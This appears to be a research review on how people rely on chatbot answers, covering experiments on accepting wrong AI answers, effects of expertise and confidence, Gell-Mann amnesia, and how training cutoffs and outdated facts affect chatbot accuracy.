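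Access to ChatGPT helped participants on average. About half of its answers were right, and people with access solved around 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people with access had behaved the same way with a more or less accurate system, access would have raised their scores whenever the system was right more than about 36% of the time.

For the film questions, whether people would do better by accepting every AI answer depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as it may be in a newspaper but not in a pub quiz. When no money was involved in Experiment 3, people working alone got 28% of the questions right, got 41% wrong and declined to answer about a third. Accepting every AI answer would therefore produce more right answers if the AI was right more than 28% of the time, but fewer wrong answers only if it was right at least 60% of the time.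 With an AI that was right 45% of the time, for example, people would end up with more true beliefs and more false ones.

The AI's accuracy on these questions also depended on the model. Marcoccia and colleagues tested the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often got the others right. Participants who copied answers from those models would have done much better without changing their habits.

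The experiments therefore show that people readily accept an AI's answer even when it is wrong, and become more confident when they do. They don't measure how much harm this causes in everyday life, which depends on how often chatbots are wrong about the things people ask, how often people check later, and how serious the mistakes are. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses decline as much when the AI is usually right. They might, but people would then be accepting mostly correct answers.

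Nobody told the participants how unreliable the AI was, so they may have relied on their experience with chatbots that are usually right. This is a fair defense of accepting a single answer, but it assumes that people would notice if their expectations were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that they often don't. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the experiment without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong on the first four questions won people over on the fifth 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had been right on all four. On an unfamiliar topic, people are unlikely to get feedback unless they look for it. Chatbots also tend to be less accurate on obscure subjects, so good experiences with them elsewhere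 may be misleading.

### Unfamiliar topics and uncertain answers

None of the results so far directly compares familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Marcoccia and colleagues used both well-known and obscure films but didn't report how well each participant knew them, and Palod and colleagues gave every participant problems that were too hard.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Jones and colleagues, who recorded how sure people were of their first answers. The assistant persuaded people to switch to its answer 89% of the time without feedback when they had been unsure (23% confident on average), and 44% of the time when they had been confident and right (95% on average). Part of this gap arises because unsure people change their answers more easily anyway. By the researchers' formula, someone 23% confident would switch by chance about 38% of the time, and someone 95% confident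 about 3% of the time. The assistant therefore added roughly 50 points in the first case and 41 in the second. The two figures also come from separate experiments, and in the second the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

Confidence made a clearer difference to *which* answers people accepted. Across the four experiments, people who were 50% sure were almost as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one; the gap was about 1 percentage point. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to mislead. This fits Palod and colleagues' finding that people who can't verify answers have little ability to tell good ones from bad.

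Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate and more confident on those questions at first, but they were no better at resisting the assistant. The assistant was arguing a case as persuasively as it could, so expertise might help more with ordinary chatbot answers.

At least one experiment found no extra deference on unfamiliar topics. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged factual claims with help from an AI fact-checker. They drew more on their own knowledge when they had some, but agreed with the AI about equally often whether or not they knew anything about the claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which covers the same experiment, reports that participants had full knowledge of the claim only 2.5% of the time and no familiarity with it 58% of the time. The experiment therefore mostly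 compared people who knew nothing with people who knew a little. It provides good evidence that slight knowledge doesn't reduce agreement, but almost no evidence about people who know a topic well.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared groups that were further apart in familiarity, experienced tutors and members of the public, on decisions about tutoring. These decisions called for professional judgment rather than recall of facts. When the AI gave a wrong label without any explanation, members of the public ended up wrong 75.5% of the time, and even the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the gap probably reflects how they responded to the AI and not just how good they were at the task. But the gap disappeared when the AI gave written reasons for its label.

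There is therefore stronger evidence that people accept chatbot answers because they are unsure about a particular question than because they are unfamiliar with the topic. The two usually go together, but a film buff may have no idea what Monica drives, and so have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. Someone who has never studied Australian history may still be sure when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened because a grandparent was there. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who said they were more familiar with a topic were *less* accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

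## Why people override answers on topics they know, and when they fail to

A retired engineer who has read several books about the Sydney Harbour Bridge asks a chatbot which firm built it. The chatbot names Sir William Arrol & Co., but the engineer remembers that it was Dorman Long and must choose between the two answers.

Knowledge of a topic can help people judge an answer even when they don't know the correct one. Suppose the chatbot says Sydney's "suspension bridge" opened in 1937. An engineer might not remember the year but would know that the bridge is an arch, and a reply that gets the type of bridge wrong is more likely to get the date wrong too.

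People who know a topic also tend to be surer of their answers. Under the earlier rule, with a £10 stake and a £2.50 check, people should override a chatbot that is right 85% of the time only if they are more than about 94% likely to be right themselves. If the mistake about the arch leads the engineer to think this reply has only a 60% chance of being right, the threshold falls to about 82%. But the rule depends on people's actual chance of being right, and they can only judge that by how sure they feel.

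### Familiarity, confidence and knowledge

Researchers who ask whether knowledge changes reliance measure several things. *Familiarity* is how well people say they know a topic, and *confidence* is how sure they are of a particular answer. *Tested knowledge* is how often they get questions on the topic right without help. Researchers often use job titles and years of experience in place of tested knowledge, because testing people takes time.

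Familiarity and confidence ratings can differ. In *The Decision to Verify*, people rated their familiarity with the topics of six questions at about 2 out of 7 on average, but their confidence in their answers at between 7 and 8 out of 10. They could be confident about a topic they barely knew because they had seen a chatbot's answer and could search the web.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses "expert" for people who rate their own expertise highly, and notes that they may have no professional qualifications. Drawing on earlier research, it names people's belief in their own competence as the main reason they discount advice. If so, how well people choose which answers to override depends on how accurately they judge their own competence.

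An onlooker also can't easily tell how well people know a topic from the way they ask about it. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) compared novices and experts who used an AI assistant while taking a test. The novices' questions were longer, contained more jargon and seemed more expert, probably because the novices borrowed wording from the test.

### Familiarity and wrong answers

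*The Decision to Verify* provides the most detailed evidence on familiarity and confidence. In the study, 199 people answered six four-option multiple-choice questions and earned 10p per correct answer. One question was which non-primates were the first to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 displayed an answer with links beside each question, and three of the six answers each participant saw were wrong.

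People could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened Google results, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. After each question, they rated their familiarity with the topic, their confidence in their answer, and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. At the end, they rated their general trust in chatbots.

The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how each rating relates to the odds of an outcome when the other measured factors stay the same. Familiarity had a coefficient of 0.42 for agreeing with a wrong answer. This means the odds of agreeing were 1.52 times as high (*e*^0.42) for each additional standard deviation of familiarity, or about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale. With that much more familiarity, a 40% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer would become a 50% chance.

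The table converts the main coefficients in the same way. Numbers above 1 mean higher odds, and numbers below 1 mean lower odds.

| One standard deviation more of... | Agreeing when the chatbot was wrong | Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | Agreeing when the chatbot was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.52 | 0.64 | 1.42 |
| Confidence in one's answer | 0.75 | 1.46 | 1.06 (not significant) |
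| Trust in chatbots | 2.03 | 0.69 | 1.72 |
| Thinking the question hard for the chatbot | 0.15 | 2.48 | 0.21 |

People who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to answer correctly when it was wrong (a coefficient of −0.45). When the chatbot was wrong, more confident people were less likely to agree with it (−0.29) and more likely to answer correctly (0.38). In the 40% example, a more confident person's chance of agreeing with a wrong answer would fall to 33%.

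Trusting the chatbot helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected far more of both its wrong and right answers, and did slightly worse overall. A friendlier chatbot, which began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with its wrong answers, but didn't clearly make them less accurate.

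### Does familiarity mislead people?

Hardly anyone in the experiment claimed to know the topics. Someone one standard deviation above the average rated their familiarity at about 3.6 out of 7, still below the middle of the scale. The results mostly compare people who felt they knew nothing with people who felt they knew a little, so they don't show that knowing a topic well makes people worse at catching a chatbot's mistakes.

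The researchers also didn't record participants' first answers, which matters more than usual because the wrong answers they chose for the chatbot were common in search results. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Someone who had heard that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal could easily choose that answer without the chatbot's help, and might also say the topic was familiar.

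Another question was when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009, for France, as correct and 2000 as wrong. But they acknowledge that Estonia established a legal basis for internet access in 2000 and that the correct answer depends on the exact wording, so someone could be marked wrong because they knew about Estonia.

People gave their ratings after seeing the chatbot's answer and choosing their own, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Reading a fluent paragraph about mirror tests could make the topic feel more familiar. Someone who found a web page contradicting the chatbot would then say the question had been hard for it, and someone who found three pages supporting their own answer would feel confident. Part of the large effect of perceived difficulty may therefore come from people rating a question as harder for the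 chatbot because they had rejected its answer.

Because the analysis holds confidence constant, the coefficient for familiarity compares people who are equally confident but differ in familiarity. If knowledge helps people mainly by making them sure of right answers, this comparison leaves out much of the benefit.

The result still suggests that a slight sense of knowing a topic offers little protection against wrong answers, but it doesn't show that tested knowledge does harm. The six questions were deliberately difficult, with conflicting sources online, so simpler questions might give different results. The confidence result for agreement also only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046).

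### People who always check and people who never do

Browsing records show that 82 of the 199 participants opened at least one page other than an AI tool for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for only some questions. But when the researchers asked participants afterward how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking selectively. Some may have meant checking with another AI tool, but many seem to have believed they decided case by case when they mostly followed a habit.

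In the statistical model, which question people were answering explained essentially none of the variation in whether they opened a non-AI page. After accounting for the measured factors, about 90% of the remaining variation was between people. The odds of opening such a page were about a fifteenth as high for people whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher, and about 50% higher when people thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Familiarity made no clear difference.

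More checking did not clearly lead to better answers. People who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate, perhaps because web pages conflict on the questions they were asked. People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall, and the researchers suggest using a second AI tool to verify answers. But individuals did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than they usually did, so people who use several AI tools may just be more accurate to begin with.

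Knowledge of chatbots had a different effect from knowledge of the topics. People who said they understood terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" weren't clearly more likely to check the chatbot's answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, a one standard deviation increase in this knowledge multiplied their odds of answering correctly by 1.5. They may have been better at judging what they found when they checked.

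These habits may be less common outside the experiment. Most people who began the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical. People may also check more than usual when they know someone is recording their browsing.

### How much expertise protects people

Researchers who compare people with different amounts of training or experience usually find that expertise helps people reject wrong answers. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, experts were more likely than others to notice and ignore the assistant's invented facts. The experts mainly used the assistant to confirm what they already thought, while less experienced people used it to learn.

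*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
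|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown almost no effect of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. The suggestions were ratings, not chatbot explanations, so the radiologists had no text to check for errors.

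Radiologists were better at resisting a chatbot's mistakes in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation. This group gave GPT-4's diagnosis 81% to 90% of the time when it was right, depending on whether the accompanying text was also right, and 25% to 31% of the time when it was wrong. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list, so probably few of these matches happened by chance.

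Radiologists were less able to override GPT-4's mistakes when it listed its five most likely diagnoses. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they gave it between 63% and 80% of the time, compared with 30% for radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning for one diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. That is plausible, but GPT-4 was wrong on a different number of cases in each of the three formats (five, seven and four), and some of the mistakes may have been easier to spot.

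Training in how AI systems fail doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered diagnostic recommendations on six cases. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations on three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

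Doctors given only unaltered recommendations got the main diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for doctors given altered recommendations on three of the six cases. These averages include the three cases where both groups had unaltered recommendations, so the gap on the other three was probably about twice as large.

No group in that trial worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors did worse with the altered recommendations than they would have with no help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below its starting level. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

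### Experts who reject right answers

Experts' confidence can lead them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Before chatbots were widely used, researchers asked 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals to make four estimates, including the chance that Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the EU by July 2017. Everyone then saw the same advice, attributed to either people or an algorithm, and could revise their estimates.

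The professionals gave less weight than members of the public to advice from either an algorithm or other people. Members of the public gave more weight to the algorithm than to people, and their forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice came from the algorithm. Discounting the advice made the professionals less accurate, even though forecasting geopolitical events was closer to their work. The two groups also differed in other ways, such as age and sex, so expertise may not be the only reason for these results.

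People's general tendency to give their own views too much weight also appeared in another experiment by the same researchers. In that experiment, 88% of people chose to base their pay on an algorithm's estimate rather than a stranger's, but only 66% chose the algorithm's estimate over their own.

The best-known result with chatbots comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The researchers scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

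The scores can't distinguish doctors who saw the right diagnosis and rejected it from doctors who never saw an answer that would have scored 92%. So this result doesn't establish that doctors overrode a better diagnostician, though it is often taken as evidence that they did. Some may never have seen such an answer because they wrote their own instructions for GPT-4, while the researchers had carefully refined the instructions it received when working alone. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, took poor prompting as one possible explanation and tested a version of GPT-4 designed to work through cases with doctors.

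*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by showing every doctor the same chatbot suggestions. In the study, 42 orthopedic doctors in China diagnosed 40 written cases of rare diseases. They then saw a main diagnosis and five alternatives from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that these might be wrong, and diagnosed the cases again. The model's main diagnosis was right in 36 cases, so a doctor who copied it every time would have scored 90%. The 27 intermediate-level doctors improved from 42% correct to 69%, and the 15 senior doctors from 59% to 83%.

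Of the 1,680 pairs of diagnoses, 435 went from wrong to right and 437 stayed wrong. The model's four mistakes can account for at most 168 of those that stayed wrong (42 doctors times four cases). So in at least 269 instances, doctors saw the right diagnosis ranked first and still gave a wrong one. They took at most 62% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a right one.

No doctor changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. This is only weak evidence that the doctors could resist bad advice, because most of them had already misdiagnosed the four cases that the model got wrong and so had few correct answers to abandon.

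The published counts imply that the senior doctors' correction rate was between about 60% and 75%, higher than the intermediate doctors' rate of between 46% and 56%. This doesn't fit the idea that expertise simply makes people resist advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, supports that idea and reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. The senior doctors in Li and colleagues' study may have found it easier to recognize a right diagnosis because they knew which symptoms should go with it. The national security professionals saw only a number, and they couldn't tell from a forecast of 54% whether it was a good one.

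If that explanation is right, some underreliance comes from too little knowledge rather than too much confidence. An intermediate doctor who has never seen a rare disease may not be convinced when the model names it, and may return to a more common diagnosis. The doctors' attitudes don't explain the difference, since the two groups were about equally positive about the model, and doctors who liked it more didn't improve more. However, the doctors made both diagnoses on the same day, and no comparison group tried again without help, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

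Help from a chatbot can also narrow the gap between experts and others. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested 28 doctors at four levels of experience on five cases of rare blood disease. The specialists did better at first, but the groups no longer differed significantly after seeing the chatbot's suggestions. With only seven doctors in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

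How much experts underrely on AI seems to depend on the task. Gor and colleagues found that experienced trivia players missed few chances to adopt a correct AI answer. In medicine, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that GPT-4 modestly helped doctors in a later trial, and that the benefits may be larger when doctors have AI training or the system is built to work with them.

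### Gell-Mann amnesia

An expert who catches a chatbot making mistakes in their own field has reason to be more careful with its answers on other subjects, but may not be. The novelist Michael Crichton called a similar habit in newspaper readers *Gell-Mann amnesia*. Nielsen recounts in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia* that Crichton named it after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it, and joked that a famous name would make the idea seem more important.

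Crichton, in a passage reposted by the forum user FundMECFSResearch, describes a reader who finds a newspaper article on a subject they know well to be full of errors. Some articles even reverse cause and effect, and Crichton called these "wet streets cause rain" stories. The reader then turns the page and trusts the coverage of national or international affairs. The essayist ephektikoi argues in *Understanding the World* that people can treat AI-generated text the same way.

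This argument comes from everyday experience, and no published experiment appears to have tested it with chatbots. A good test would randomly assign experts to see either right or wrong answers in their own field, confirm that the second group noticed the mistakes, and then give everyone the same answers on a subject they didn't know. If both groups accepted equally many of those answers, the second group would have shown the amnesia that Crichton described.

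Existing experiments address similar questions but don't answer this one. Jones and colleagues found that an AI assistant's wrong answers to four questions barely reduced its influence on participants' answers to the fifth, but participants received no feedback and may not have noticed the mistakes. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode more wrong answers when they received feedback and rewards, but all the puzzles were of a similar kind.

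How much an expert *should* change their mind depends on whether accuracy in one field predicts accuracy in another. Suppose the engineer thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good, meaning right 95% of the time on every subject, or poor, meaning right 70% of the time. The engineer should at first expect 82.5% of its answers to be right. If it then gets two of five bridge questions wrong, the chance that it is good falls to about 6%, and the engineer should expect about 72% of its answers on other subjects to be right. If its accuracy on bridges were unrelated to its accuracy on cooking, the mistakes would be no reason to doubt its recipes.

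A chatbot's mistakes on a topic users know are probably limited evidence about its answers on other topics. They might be better evidence than a newspaper's mistakes, because the same model answers questions about both bridges and cooking, whereas different journalists write a newspaper's science and foreign news. But experts may also ask harder questions in their own field. An engineer who catches an error about the steel in a bridge's hinges may still reasonably believe the chatbot's answer about how long to boil an egg.

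## How the age of a topic affects reliance

Someone who asks a chatbot when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened may accept the answer at once but check what the same chatbot says about last week's election. The usual reasoning is that a model has had many chances to learn about the 1930s and few to learn about last week. This reasoning can be a good guide to accuracy, but it conflates three different things people call recency.

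### Three meanings of "recent"

An *event* can be recent, like last week's election. A *fact* can be one that changes often, like the price of a train ticket. And the *information* behind a chatbot's answer can be new or old, depending on the model's training cutoff and on whether the system looked anything up. Three questions show how these come apart:

| Question | Age of the subject | Does the answer change? | Is old training text enough? |
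|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open? | Old | Never | Yes |
| What is the toll for driving across it? | Old | From time to time | Only until the toll changes |
| Who won the 2026 World Cup final? | Recent | Never | No, if the text ends before the final |

A question about an old subject can have a new answer. For example, an old bridge may have a new toll, so a user who trusts a chatbot's answer about the toll because the bridge is old may not bring enough money.

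A little arithmetic shows what matters. Suppose a fact changes at random moments, on average once every *T* years, and the chatbot's information is *A* years old. The chance that its answer is out of date is

1 − *e*^(−*A*/*T*)

If officials serve eight years on average, year-old information about who holds an office is wrong about 12% of the time. If a toll changes every two years on average, year-old information about it is wrong about 39% of the time. The year the bridge opened never changes, so information about it does not go out of date.

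Although the formula doesn't include a topic's age, age is a rough guide to *T* because history changes less than current affairs. Age also matters because a recent event may fall after the training cutoff.

### Why older topics seem safer

One reason to think a chatbot is more reliable on older topics is that plenty has been written about them since the facts were settled, whereas early reports of a new event are few and often contain mistakes that later reports correct.

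Many people have also heard of training cutoffs or received an outdated answer from a chatbot. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a cutoff of September 2021, so people who asked it about the news in early 2023 soon found that it lacked recent information.

Web retrieval weakens the second reason. If the system finds a page from last week, *A* falls from a year to a week, and the chance of naming the wrong official falls from 12% to about 0.2%. The second reason still holds when the system doesn't search, when it finds outdated pages, or when an event is so new that nobody has written a reliable account of it.

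The first reason also has limits, because people may have written very little about an old topic. Most of the films in the "I don't know" experiments were years old, but the model still invented answers about details that few people had written about.

### Accuracy by date

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the date of an event affected the accuracy of three models, which are now old. GPT-4o-mini wrote more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions from articles published between 2020 and 2024 on Wikinews, a volunteer-written news site. The models answered first from memory and then with three retrieved Wikinews passages. Each cell in the table gives accuracy from memory, followed by accuracy with retrieval.

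| Year of the news | GPT-3.5 (cutoff September 2021) | GPT-4o-mini (cutoff October 2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (cutoff July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 69% / 78% | 76% / 85% | 90% / 81% |
| 2021 | 67% / 79% | 72% / 86% | 85% / 77% |
| 2022 | 70% / 83% | 80% / 89% | 90% / 81% |
| 2023 | 64% / 75% | 77% / 87% | 84% / 73% |
| 2024 | 60% / 78% | 67% / 83% | 82% / 75% |

Answering from memory, all three models did worst on the 2024 questions, which fits the view that chatbots are more reliable on older topics. But accuracy didn't collapse at the training cutoff. GPT-3.5 did best on news from 2022, after its training text had ended. It probably got many of those answers by picking the most plausible of the options given, and people who type open questions don't supply options. The test may therefore understate how much a topic's date affected accuracy for ordinary users.

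The trend also depended on who wrote the questions. When Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote them from the same articles, DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% on the 2021 questions and 76% on the 2024 questions.

Retrieval almost closed the accuracy gap between 2020 and 2024 questions for the two GPT models, but it made DeepSeek-V3 less accurate in every year. The problem seems to have been finding the right passage, because when Huang and colleagues supplied the whole article behind each 2024 question, DeepSeek-V3 got 97% right and GPT-3.5 got 92%.

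### Changes that a question doesn't mention

Newer systems search much better and rarely make mistakes when someone asks directly whether a fact has changed. They make mistakes more often when the question gives no hint of the change. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of a five-day trip to Normandy. Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the Bayeux Tapestry Museum had closed until October 2027 when asked whether it was open, but recommended it as an afternoon stop when asked for an itinerary. Because the tapestry is more than 900 years old, a user might feel safe relying on a chatbot's answer about it.

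The researchers tested this with 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of all eight models. For example, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare died on March 5, 2026. The direct question was whether Hoare was alive, and the indirect one was which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword to a new book. If a model suggested Hoare, it had not taken his death into account.

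A model might leave Hoare out by chance, which would look like success. To prevent this, the researchers first asked each model the indirect question three times with web search off, and kept the question only if the model recommended the person every time. They then turned search on and tested each model on up to 200 questions of each type.

The table shows accuracy for the six models that used their providers' own search tools. Reasoning effort, which is how much text a model works through before it answers, was set high.

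| Model | Deaths, asked directly | Deaths, not mentioned | Offices, asked directly | Offices, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 72.5% | 99% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69% | 96% | 85.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |

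The median gap between direct and indirect questions about deaths was 27.5 points, and it grew to 40.5 points at low effort. For questions about offices, the gap was 15 points, and it grew to 18.7 points at low effort.

Most of the failures happened because the models didn't search for the relevant information. To see what they searched for, Phukan and colleagues also gave all eight models the same search tool and told them to search before answering anything time-sensitive. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least three-quarters of the failures on deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 23% of these questions at high effort and 68% at low effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80% of the time at either effort level.

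The researchers suggest that models more readily check who holds an office because officeholders change routinely. In the formula's terms, the models behave as though they respond to *T*. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it fails badly when a rare change, such as a death, rules out an answer altogether.

These error rates are far higher than users would see on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only questions that a model would get wrong without searching. The indirect questions also ask for suggestions rather than single facts. But factual questions can contain the same kind of unstated assumption. Someone who asks which bus goes to the Bayeux Tapestry Museum assumes that it is open, and may get the correct bus number but arrive to find the museum closed.

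### When a model has learned the new fact but gives the old one

A later training cutoff doesn't guarantee a current answer. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units with 3,321. Hòa Hiệp, for example, used to be in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu and is now part of Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used the reform to test 67 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

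In the main experiment, models without web search answered questions about which province a ward was in. The researchers counted a model as having information about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 models passed.

Those 20 models often gave the old province when the question said nothing about time. Fourteen of them gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, among the better ones, did so 52% of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent month and year to the question, with no mention of any reform, brought six models to 100%, so those six had the new fact available but didn't reliably give it when the question had no date.

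Phan and Nguyen suggest that the old map may dominate chatbot answers because so much older text describes it. If so, the abundance of text that makes a chatbot reliable about 1932 also makes it more likely to keep giving an outdated answer that was correct for decades. A chatbot's answers may therefore be unsafe to rely on even when the subject is well documented.

The models' outdated answers are partly defensible, because a question that names an abolished district could reasonably be about the old map. When the researchers asked about wards by their current names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the new province first, but a DeepSeek model still gave the old one for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

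In 70% of its answers to plain questions, Fable 5.1 gave the old province and then mentioned the change, which at least warns an attentive reader. Many other models gave only the old province, so a user who didn't already know about the reform would have no reason to doubt the answer.

Where the date appears also matters. Developers can put today's date in the hidden instructions a model receives before the user's question. With reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models given the date this way still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and "as of" in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. A user who asks "As of December 2026, which province is this ward in?" may therefore get a better answer than one who relies on the system to account for the date.

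But adding a date can also turn a right answer into a wrong one by hinting that something may have changed. When a date was added, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly moved some wards to a neighboring province. Their accuracy on wards that hadn't changed province fell by about 20 points.

Retrieval didn't fully solve the problem when both old and new pages were available. In a separate test, the researchers gave models passages from both before and after the reform. Seven small models that hadn't learned about the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, and labeling the passages with their dates lowered these rates by at most 4 percentage points. Five models that had learned about the reform gave outdated answers no more than 5% of the time, but they also differed from the small models in size or provider, so their knowledge of the reform may not fully explain the gap.

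### News from chatbots

News combines recent events with facts that change quickly, so people who distrust chatbots on new topics can be expected to avoid them for news. Haner reports that 65% of US adults never got news from chatbots in August 2026, while 15% did at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Only 1% preferred to get their news this way. In Pew's earlier survey, far more people used chatbots to search for information.

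Two other Pew reports fit the same pattern. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% did so. Reed (2026) found in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that seven in ten adults turn to search engines for news at least some of the time, often because they want to verify a story or find further details.

These figures are consistent with a preference for chatbots on older topics, but they don't establish one. People had news apps, television and search engines before they had chatbots, and they may have kept using them. Someone with no interest in the elections wouldn't ask a chatbot about them, however much they trusted it.

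Of the people who ever get news from chatbots, 57% say they encounter inaccuracies at least sometimes. These 57% make up about 20% of all adults. Their answers reflect what they notice, so they don't measure how often chatbots are wrong. People who accept an outdated answer won't report it as inaccurate, and some people may call a true story inaccurate because they dislike it.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 audit in which 45% of AI answers had at least one significant problem. Some of these were problems with sources, so this doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were false. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a more recent test with more encouraging results, in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by foreign countries.

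Neither result compares news with older topics. A 45% error rate on news would be a reason to rely on chatbots more for history than for news only if their error rate on history, measured by the same standard, were lower.

### How people react to old information

*Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who lost trust in a chatbot because it was out of date. In the study, 25 people played a game about disinformation on a simulated online forum, each with a chatbot to help. One player asked for Singapore's gross domestic product, and the chatbot answered US$36.3 billion, which the player recognized as about a tenth of the true figure. The player then asked what year it was, and the chatbot said 2022.

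Lim and colleagues say that this undermined the chatbot's credibility. The player was right to distrust the figure, but the training cutoff is a poor explanation for the error, since Singapore's economy didn't grow tenfold in a few years. The chatbot simply got a well-documented number wrong. Someone who blamed the cutoff might wrongly conclude that the chatbot's older figures were reliable.

Players in general also complained about outdated information, but the detailed account comes from this one person. The chatbot was a small open model, weaker than the best commercial ones of the time. Even the researchers could only place its effective cutoff between September 2021 and January 2024, which suggests how hard it would be for an ordinary user to estimate *A*.

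The evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study were more forgiving. Three members of the research team rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written them. One question, from 2025, was why crime was rising in Portugal. ChatGPT used data from 2023 and stated the year, and all three evaluators still scored its answer well. DeepSeek cited nothing later than 2021. The evaluators were less satisfied with its answer, but only one mentioned the answer's credibility.

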